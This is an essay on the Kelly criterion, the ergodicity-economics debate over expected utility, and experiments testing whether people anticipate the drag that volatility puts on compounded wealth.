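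He defends the strategy by arguing that it works well in practice. He points to Warren Buffett and George Soros, whose concentrated portfolios resemble those of Kelly bettors, though he admits that the evidence for this is circumstantial. A list of famous winners is weak support anyway, because it leaves out people who invested the same way and failed.

Ziemba also quotes a more useful observation from the economist Harry Markowitz. The growth-maximising strategy doesn't approach the best possible result if the utility of final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer, but it does become optimal in the long run if people instead have a fixed utility for their growth rate.

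The two assumptions lead to different advice because small differences in growth become large differences in money. Over 1,000 rounds, a shortfall of 0.01 in the average log return divides final wealth by about 22,000. As the rounds go on, a shortfall of that size becomes less likely, but it divides final wealth by a larger number. This second effect matters to someone who cares about the money, but not to someone who cares only about the growth rate. Breiman's theorems can't show which of these a person should care about.

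For fair bets, the choice makes no difference to Tom, Dick or Harriet. At even odds, a person with relative risk aversion γ who knows that a coin lands heads with probability p should choose the stake that satisfies

(1 + f) / (1 − f) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/γ)

For logarithmic utility, this gives Kelly's stake of 2p − 1. With a fair coin, the right-hand side is 1 for every positive γ, so the best stake is zero.

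| Utility | Best stake, 60% coin | 55% coin | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 100% | 100% | any |
| √w (Tom) | 38.5% | 19.8% | 0 |
| ln w (Dick) | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| −1/w (Harriet) | 10.1% | 5.0% | 0 |

Samuelson and the defenders of Kelly disagree about the left-hand columns. Ziemba says that Tom overbets and will eventually go bankrupt. On the 60% coin, Tom's median wealth still grows, but only by about 0.1% a round. After 100 rounds it is 111, compared with 749 for Dick. Yet by Tom's own utility, his plan is worth as much to him as a guaranteed 5,050, and Dick's only 1,979.

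### Histories that almost never happen

Tom prefers a plan with a much lower median because he gives weight to histories in which he is unusually lucky. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2026) show that over a long horizon, the expected utility of an investor like Tom, with constant γ, depends almost entirely on histories with one particular frequency of good and bad results. That frequency differs from the typical one unless γ is 1.

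Two effects compete. Histories with more heads bring more wealth, but they are also rarer. For someone with square-root utility who stakes 20% on a fair coin, the balance between the two is the maximum, over all possible shares of heads q, of

q ln 1.2 + (1 − q) ln 0.8 − 2·D(q‖½)

The first two terms are the average log return in histories with that share of heads. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the share from one half, which measures how quickly such histories become rare with more rounds. The factor of 2 is 1/(1 − γ). The expression is largest at a q of about 55%, where it equals −0.0102, the same loss of 1.0% a round as in the certainty equivalent.

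A direct calculation gives the same share. To find the average of √w, we weight each history by the square root of its final wealth, so each head contributes a factor of √1.2 and each tail √0.8. √1.2 is 55.05% of their sum. Weighting by wealth instead gives the 60% coin used earlier to find who holds the money.

| Utility | Share of heads in the histories that matter most | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
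| linear | 60% | 0 |
| √w | 55% | 1.0% |
| ln w | 50% | 2.0% |
| −1/w | 40% | 4.0% |

A bettor who stakes 20% needs slightly more than 55% heads to break even. The square-root bettor's expected utility therefore comes mostly from histories in which they roughly break even, while Harriet's expected utility depends on histories in which she loses more than usual.

These histories are common at first. After 100 tosses, 18% of bettors have at least 55 heads. After 10,000 tosses, nearly all of the square-root bettor's expected utility comes from histories with 5,253 heads or more, which together have a probability of about one in 4.5 million.

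On a fair bet, giving so much weight to lucky histories halves the loss per round compared with logarithmic utility, but the certainty equivalent still shrinks toward zero. On a favourable coin, it can change behaviour a great deal. Eden and colleagues show that any investor with constant γ acts like a Kelly investor with distorted beliefs. On the 60% coin, Tom stakes 38.5%, as Dick would on a 69% coin, while Harriet bets as Dick would on a 55% coin. The same distortion leaves a fair coin's probability at one half.

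They also show that knowing in advance how often each result will occur doesn't raise the long-run growth rate of such an investor's certainty equivalent. With a fair coin, for example, someone who knew the total number of heads beforehand, but not their order, could choose the best constant fraction for that total. If they had square-root utility and the run of tosses was long, that knowledge would be worth about as much as doubling their wealth once. It would be worth no more over a million tosses than over ten thousand, because the share of heads gets closer to one half as the number of tosses grows.

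Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should think this way. They mention one writer who wants expected-utility theory to take account of the fear of catastrophes, and another who considers people fanatics if they are moved by tiny chances of enormous rewards.

### Can one defend Kelly without mentioning utility?

Many people who like the Kelly criterion don't want to justify it with a utility function. They may not know their own, but they know they want a rule they can keep using without being ruined. In their view, the rule is about repeated bets, and the logarithm appears only because each bet multiplies wealth by some factor.

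Repeating a bet doesn't by itself change the best choice for someone with linear utility. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so whatever is best for one round is also best for a thousand. The same is true of Tom and Harriet, so having many rounds ahead doesn't move either of them toward Dick's choice. Ziemba cites results from the late 1960s by Samuelson and Jan Mossin that investors with power utility should keep the same mix of assets in every period if returns are independent.

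Another defence is that Kelly betting maximises the typical outcome, such as the median. This is true over long runs, but the median is a poor guide to risk in general because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Someone who judged by the median alone would accept a 49% chance of losing everything for a 51% chance of gaining a little.

A competitive person may want to finish ahead of everyone else, and Kelly betting limits a rival's chance of finishing far ahead. The rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the rival has at most a 1/k chance of being at least k times as rich. But a rival can finish slightly ahead more than half the time, contrary to one version of this argument. On a fair coin, the Kelly bettor stakes nothing, while Proctor's player, who doubles the stake after each loss and has enough money for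 ten tosses, finishes a single venture ahead with probability 1,023/1,024.

We can also avoid the logarithm by using a geometric expectation, which raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, instead of multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding. For one toss of a fair coin, this is the ordinary geometric mean, 97.98 in the running example. It is a sum of money, so it is easier to interpret than an average logarithm. Kelly bettors can then choose the stake with the highest geometric expectation without mentioning utility. But Bernoulli obtained the same number from logarithmic utility, so someone who prefers Tom's or Harriet's choices will ask why they should use this average rather than another.

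People who raise these objections can still think the Kelly criterion is a good rule of thumb. If its advice seems sensible to someone and maximising expected money seems reckless, that suggests their utility is closer to logarithmic than to linear.

### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to remove utility from the foundations of the subject. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) starts from a lottery with an infinite expected payout for which most people would pay very little. Bernoulli explained their reluctance by logarithmic utility. Peters argues that the mistake was to take an expected value at all. In his account, an expected value averages over parallel universes, but a person can collect money in only one of them, so the average over time is what matters to that person.

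The resulting formula is mathematically the same as Bernoulli's but has a different justification. For Peters, the logarithm reflects how wealth grows, not personal taste. He therefore rejects Cramer's square root, which Bernoulli had accepted.

The approach is now known as ergodicity economics. Its central postulate, stated in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018), is that individuals maximise the time-average growth rate of their wealth. To apply it, Peters and Gell-Mann look for an ergodic measure of change, meaning one whose expected value is constant and whose average over time converges to that value with probability one. The change in the logarithm of wealth qualifies if gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and the change in wealth itself qualifies if they are fixed sums. Under this approach, a person does not choose a utility function,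 because the way the bets are repeated determines what to maximise.

Peters and Gell-Mann's main example is a coin that raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, while median wealth falls by about 5%, and they conclude that it is unwise to keep playing. Most expected-utility maximisers would agree. Even someone with square-root utility would narrowly refuse, because playing a round with 100 is worth the same to them as having 99.93 for certain. Only people whose γ is below a cutoff slightly under ½ would accept, and they are mistaken according to ergodicity economics.

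Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility ranks probability distributions, including those for a decision made only once, and was never an average over universes or over time. Whenever people weigh a risk, they imagine outcomes that won't happen, and the average can be a useful guide even if nobody receives it.

They also construct a case in which choosing the higher expected growth rate is a bad decision. Someone has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves less than half a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with 99.99% probability, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. Someone who chooses B has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But A has the higher expected growth rate, because B's rare loss is so large on a logarithmic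 scale.

The example is an equally good objection to logarithmic utility, which also favours A. A supporter of Peters could answer that three rounds are too few for a time average to be meaningful, and that over a very long run B almost surely does worse. But anyone who gives that answer can no longer claim that the growth rate should guide short series of bets.

Toda objects that ergodicity economics explains too little. He describes an investor who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income and decides in each period how much to spend and how much to invest. A doctoral student in economics can solve this problem once the utility function is given, but Toda doubts that growth maximisation is of any use in solving it. Doctor and colleagues make a similar point about people who need more money while raising children.

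Toda's argument does not fully support the word "pseudoscience" in his title. He bases the charge on a lack of testable predictions, yet he derives one himself. Growth maximisers should hold a fraction μ/s² of their wealth in the risky asset, while expected-utility maximisers should hold μ/(γs²), where γ can vary from person to person. An experiment on a related prediction, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, reports that people's choices were closer to logarithmic utility when gains were proportional to wealth and closer to linear utility when gains were fixed sums, though Doctor and colleagues dispute the analysis. Fair bets can't be used to test Toda's two formulas against each other, because both give a fraction of zero when μ is zero.

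### Fair bets on which the theories disagree

Expected-utility theory and ergodicity economics disagree about someone with linear utility who stakes a constant fraction of their wealth on a fair coin. Under expected-utility theory, the bet is not a mistake, since the person neither gains nor loses by their own standard. According to ergodicity economics, it is a mistake because their wealth shrinks over time. The disagreement is sharper for someone who likes risk. A person with the utility w² values each round as a gain of 2%, while their median wealth falls at the same rate.

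If someone bets a flat 20 ducats on every toss, whatever their wealth, their expected change per round is zero, and so is their average change over time. The bet is therefore neutral by the criterion that Peters and Gell-Mann use for fixed sums. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, however, the first toss is as bad as losing about 2 ducats for a player who has 100. Peters and Gell-Mann regard fixed sums as a realistic model only for bets that are very small compared with wealth, and for those the difference hardly matters. For someone with 10,000 ducats and logarithmic utility, staking 1 on a fair coin is equivalent to losing 0.00005.

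The two views differ more clearly on a single toss. Peters and Gell-Mann think it makes little sense to treat a gamble as outside time, because its result affects what a person can do afterwards. They concede that their methods offer little insight into a player who tosses a coin once and then dies. Expected-utility theory treats that toss like any other. If the player has 100, stakes 20 and leaves the money to heirs, and values what they receive by its logarithm, the toss is as bad as a certain loss of 2.02.

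## Do people see the loss coming?

Most people don't expect the loss unless someone works it out for them. In a Berlin experiment, 98% of the students without this help overestimated the typical value of an investment that usually shrinks, most of them by a factor of nine or more. Other experiments suggest that people become more cautious when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, but they can be cautious without knowing that a bet tends to shrink their money. None of these experiments had people stake a constant fraction of their wealth on a fair coin, and most offered bets that favoured the player.

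### Guessing the typical result

In *Hidden Skewness* (2014), Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues asked 128 students at the Technical University of Berlin to consider a security that costs 10,000 euros. Each month for a year, its price rises by 70% or falls by 60%, with equal probability. It gains 5% a month on average, so its mean value after twelve months is 17,959 euros. But one rise and one fall together multiply the price by 0.68, so the median is only 989 euros.

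In each choice, the students picked between two ways to win a fixed bonus of 5 euros. They could take an even chance of the bonus, or they could bet that the security would end the year above a certain price. The better choice was the one more likely to pay the bonus, however much a student liked risk, whereas a decision about whether to buy the security would have depended on their attitude to risk. The prices ran from 100 to 250,000 euros in ten steps, and the price at which a student stopped betting on the security showed roughly what they thought its median price would be.

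None of the students who knew only the monthly rule put the median in the correct range of 500 to 2,000 euros in the first round. The most common answer, given by 41%, was between 9,000 and 12,000 euros, close to the starting price. These students bet that the security would end above 9,000 euros, which happens only 19% of the time, when they could have had an even chance of the bonus. After each round the students saw one randomly drawn final price, but 86% still put the median above 2,000 euros in the fifth round.

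A second group of students also got a page of explanation, and 70% of them answered correctly in the first round. This suggests the task wasn't too confusing. The result is weaker evidence that the explanation taught them about compounding, because the page listed the security's chance of earning the bonus at every price.

Ensthaler and colleagues think that people treat percentages as fixed sums. The first month brings a gain of 7,000 euros or a loss of 6,000, and someone who expects the same sums every month would estimate the median at 16,000. In the running example, this person would expect to have about 100 after a hundred tosses of the fair coin, but the median is 13.

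Someone could also reach nearly the same answer by correctly compounding the average gain of 5% a month and then mistaking the result, 17,959 euros, for the typical outcome. The experiment can't distinguish these two mistakes, because both answers fall between 12,000 and 20,000 euros. Only 20% of the students without help chose that range. Students who chose a figure near the starting price may have thought that the rises and falls would cancel, or they may just have switched near the middle of the list.

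### A nearly fair investment

Ensthaler and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 175 undergraduates at University College London, and two of its six versions are close to the running example. In these, a £100 investment rises by 21.2% or falls by 18.9% each period, for an average gain of just over 1%.

| Periods | Median | Mean | Overestimated the median, first round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
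| 14 | £89 | £117 | 55% | 62% |
| 140 | £30 | £496 | 93% | 79% |

Each group had only about 30 people, so the 55% isn't clearly more than half. With 140 periods, though, nearly everyone overestimated the median at first, and most still did after seeing four sample results.

The students, who had calculators, could compound steady growth and had trouble only when gains and losses were mixed. Another group considered an investment that grew by either 1.1% or 1.2% in every period, which turns £100 into about £496 over 140 periods. In the first round 41% underestimated that amount, and by the fifth only 10% did. People who treat percentages as fixed sums would have expected about £261, so that mistake doesn't explain these answers.

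Students also estimated the chance that the volatile investment would make a profit. Their average answers were 47% for 14 periods and 41% for 140, compared with true chances of about 40% and 34%. If they had treated the percentages as fixed sums, they would have said about 60% and 78%. So on average they had some idea that a loss was more likely than a profit, even though they underestimated its size. But answers near 50% could also come from people who weren't sure.

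The remaining versions used past returns of the German share index DAX over 2,000 trading days. Between 86% and 97% of students, depending on the round, underestimated how widely the results would vary for a fund that tripled the index's daily moves, compared with 23% to 40% for an ordinary index fund. But contrary to Ensthaler and colleagues' prediction, students were no more likely to overestimate the tripled fund's median than the ordinary fund's. A later version of *Hidden Skewness* reports that the general bias persists across different kinds of feedback, incentive sizes and market settings.

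### Half an hour with a favourable coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and let them bet on a simulated coin for thirty minutes. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at financial firms. The instructions stated in bold type that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their money on either side, and they kept what they had at the end, up to a limit of $250 that they learned about only when they came close to it.

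The Kelly stake for this coin is 20% of current wealth. Simulated players who always bet 10%, 15% or 20% reached the limit about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players finished with $200 or more, and 28% went broke, which Haghani and Dewey define as finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players. Haghani and Dewey assumed that a player could fit about 300 tosses into half an hour, but the players averaged 119, partly because those who went broke or reached the limit stopped early. In 119 tosses, someone who always stakes 20% reaches $250 only about two thirds of the time, but finishes with less than $2 about 1% of the time. Slow play therefore doesn't explain why so many people went broke.

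The average stake was 15% of current wealth. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, describe this as relatively close to the stake that maximises growth, but note that it varied a lot. The growth rate depends on each stake, not only on the average. Someone who bets 30% on half the tosses and nothing on the rest also averages 15%, but their log wealth grows less than half as fast as it would with a steady 15%.

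The real players were more erratic than that. Eighteen bet everything on a single toss, some raised their stakes after losses, and others kept to small fixed sums. In interviews after the game, Haghani and Dewey found that betting a constant proportion of wealth was surprisingly unintuitive to the players. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them still did poorly.

A player who bet everything may still have understood compounding. The $25 was a gift, and losing it would hardly affect most people's finances. Someone with linear utility who doesn't expect a limit on winnings should bet everything on heads every time. Betting on tails is harder to defend, because it loses 20% of the stake on average. 41 players did this at least once, and 29 did it more than five times. The 13 who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so after a run of heads, perhaps because they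 thought tails was due. Because players made so many different mistakes, it is hard to say how many failed to see that betting too much shrinks wealth even when the coin is favourable.

### Fixed sums and percentages

If people sense that percentage gains and losses don't cancel, they should choose differently when a gamble changes their money by a percentage than when it changes it by a fixed sum. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* describes a test of this that Meder and colleagues ran in Copenhagen in 2017. They gave 18 people 1,000 kroner each, about $155, on each of two days. On one day, each of nine abstract images added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other, each of nine new images multiplied the participant's money by a fixed factor.

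Participants first learned how each image affected their balance by watching the images change it more than 300 times. Then they lay in a brain scanner and made 312 choices between two gambles, without seeing the results. Each gamble gave an even chance of getting either of two images. At the end of the day, the experimenters randomly picked ten of the gambles each participant had chosen and applied them to that participant's money.

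Bonna, in *Experiments in ergodicity*, lists the outcomes. The fixed sums ran from −428 to +428 kroner in equal steps and averaged zero. The factors ran from 0.45 to 2.23, each about 1.22 times the one before. Their logarithms averaged about zero, but the factors themselves averaged 1.14, so the percentage gambles were favourable on average, like Shannon's asset. Here is one choice that participants could face in both forms:

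| Gamble | With fixed sums | With percentages, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| best or worst image | +428 or −428 (mean 0) | 2,230 or 450 (mean 1,340, geometric mean about 1,000) |
| third-best or fourth-worst image | +214 or −107 (mean +53.5) | 1,490 or 820 (mean 1,155, geometric mean about 1,105) |

When the gambles changed wealth by percentages, someone with linear utility would choose the first gamble and someone with logarithmic utility would choose the second. From all the choices, Meder and colleagues estimated a relative risk aversion of 0.15 with fixed sums and 1.15 with percentages. These estimates are close to the values ergodicity economics predicts, which are 0 (linear utility) for fixed sums and 1 (logarithmic utility) for percentages. Every participant's estimated risk aversion was higher with percentages.

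A simpler count of choices supports only part of this. Each session included 25 choices on which people with linear and logarithmic utility would disagree. Participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time with percentages. They took it 49% of the time with fixed sums, although people with linear utility should usually have rejected it.

The experiment also doesn't show that anyone foresaw a loss. Participants had to accept one of the two gambles, so their choices show only which one they preferred, not what they expected to happen to their money.

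### Objections to the Copenhagen experiment

*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports an objection by Doctor and colleagues that Meder's team applied a static utility function to a situation that changes over time. To see why this could matter, suppose someone has logarithmic utility and 1,000 kroner, but expects to have 2,000 by the end of the day. A fixed gain or loss of 200 is then only a tenth of their expected wealth, and an analyst who assumes that they have 1,000 will estimate their risk aversion at about ½. If the gains and losses are percentages of wealth, the amount of wealth makes no difference and the analyst will correctly estimate 1, so the person's risk aversion seems to have changed when it hasn't. But to produce an estimate as low as 0.15, the person would have to expect nearly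 7,000 kroner, so expected wealth probably explains only part of the result.

The limits on payouts could also have contributed, since participants couldn't end a day with less than zero or more than 2,000 kroner. The lower limit makes large fixed losses less of a worry, and the upper limit makes large percentage gains less attractive. If participants took this into account, both limits would push their choices in the observed direction. Meder and colleagues accept that the lower limit probably matters more with fixed sums, but they think neither the limits nor the small number of participants undermines the result, since the effect was large and appeared in everyone.

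Skjold and colleagues, a team that includes Ole Peters and one of Meder's co-authors, repeated the experiment with changes meant to answer the critics. They preregistered the study and analysed data from 58 people. This time participants saw their balance throughout, every choice changed it immediately, and their pay was proportional to the final balance. Estimated risk aversion was 0.10 with fixed sums and 1.06 with percentages, and it was again higher with percentages for every participant. People who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other, so personal taste still played a part.

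The new experiment makes it unlikely that hidden balances caused the original result. But in both experiments, a much simpler habit would produce nearly the same estimates. Suppose a participant remembers only the nine images' ranks, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and picks the gamble with the higher total rank. In the table above, the first gamble scores 9 + 1 = 10 and the second 7 + 4 = 11, so the participant picks the second in both sessions.

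Because the fixed sums are evenly spaced, adding their ranks is equivalent to adding kroner, which is what someone with linear utility does. The factors are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so adding their ranks is equivalent to adding logarithms. A participant who always adds ranks therefore seems to switch from linear to logarithmic utility, and doesn't need to understand growth to do so.

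In the repeat experiment the spacing was only roughly even, so the rule would fit less exactly. Skjold and colleagues tested some simple habits, such as staying with the same side of the screen after a win, but these couldn't explain the results. They also excluded people who often failed to pick the better of two images, but they point out that someone could pass that test by knowing only the order of the images. Testing outcomes with very uneven gaps would show whether participants were using the sizes or only the ranks.

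### When people see the numbers

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues avoided the problem of remembered images by showing the numbers. They gave 81 economics students in Brussels a notional 1,000 and asked them to make 80 choices between two gambles. In half the choices, the gambles added or subtracted fixed sums, and in the other half they multiplied wealth by a factor. Apart from a few easy checks, both gambles in a pair had the same average result, but one was riskier. For example, a student might choose between gaining or losing 30% and gaining or losing 10%. The averages varied from pair to pair, so the gambles weren't generally fair. When the gambles multiplied wealth, the safer one always had the higher growth rate because of volatility drag.

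Some students saw a running clock, which was meant to make them answer more intuitively. They finished the whole set only slightly faster, in a median of 579 seconds compared with 694 for those without the clock. The two groups made similar choices when the gambles involved fixed sums, but when the gambles involved factors, the students who saw the clock chose the safer one more often.

In *The Brussels experiment*, Vanhoyweghen writes that students without a time limit were roughly indifferent between the two gambles, as people who care only about expected wealth would be. He suggests that they had time to apply what they had learned in their courses, while the hurried students relied on an intuition that favours long-run growth. If so, people who can see the numbers and have time to think may be less likely to avoid the drag than people who answer quickly.

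But students could also choose the safer gamble because they dislike risk. Some earlier studies found that people under time pressure pay more attention to bad outcomes, though others found that they take more risks. If time pressure had only made the students more cautious in general, they should have been more cautious with fixed sums too, and they weren't.

Another possible explanation is that only the six students with the highest final balances won money, so a safe, middling result was worth nothing. With factors, a run of lucky results compounds, so risky choices are a better way to finish near the top. Students with more time may have been more likely to notice this.
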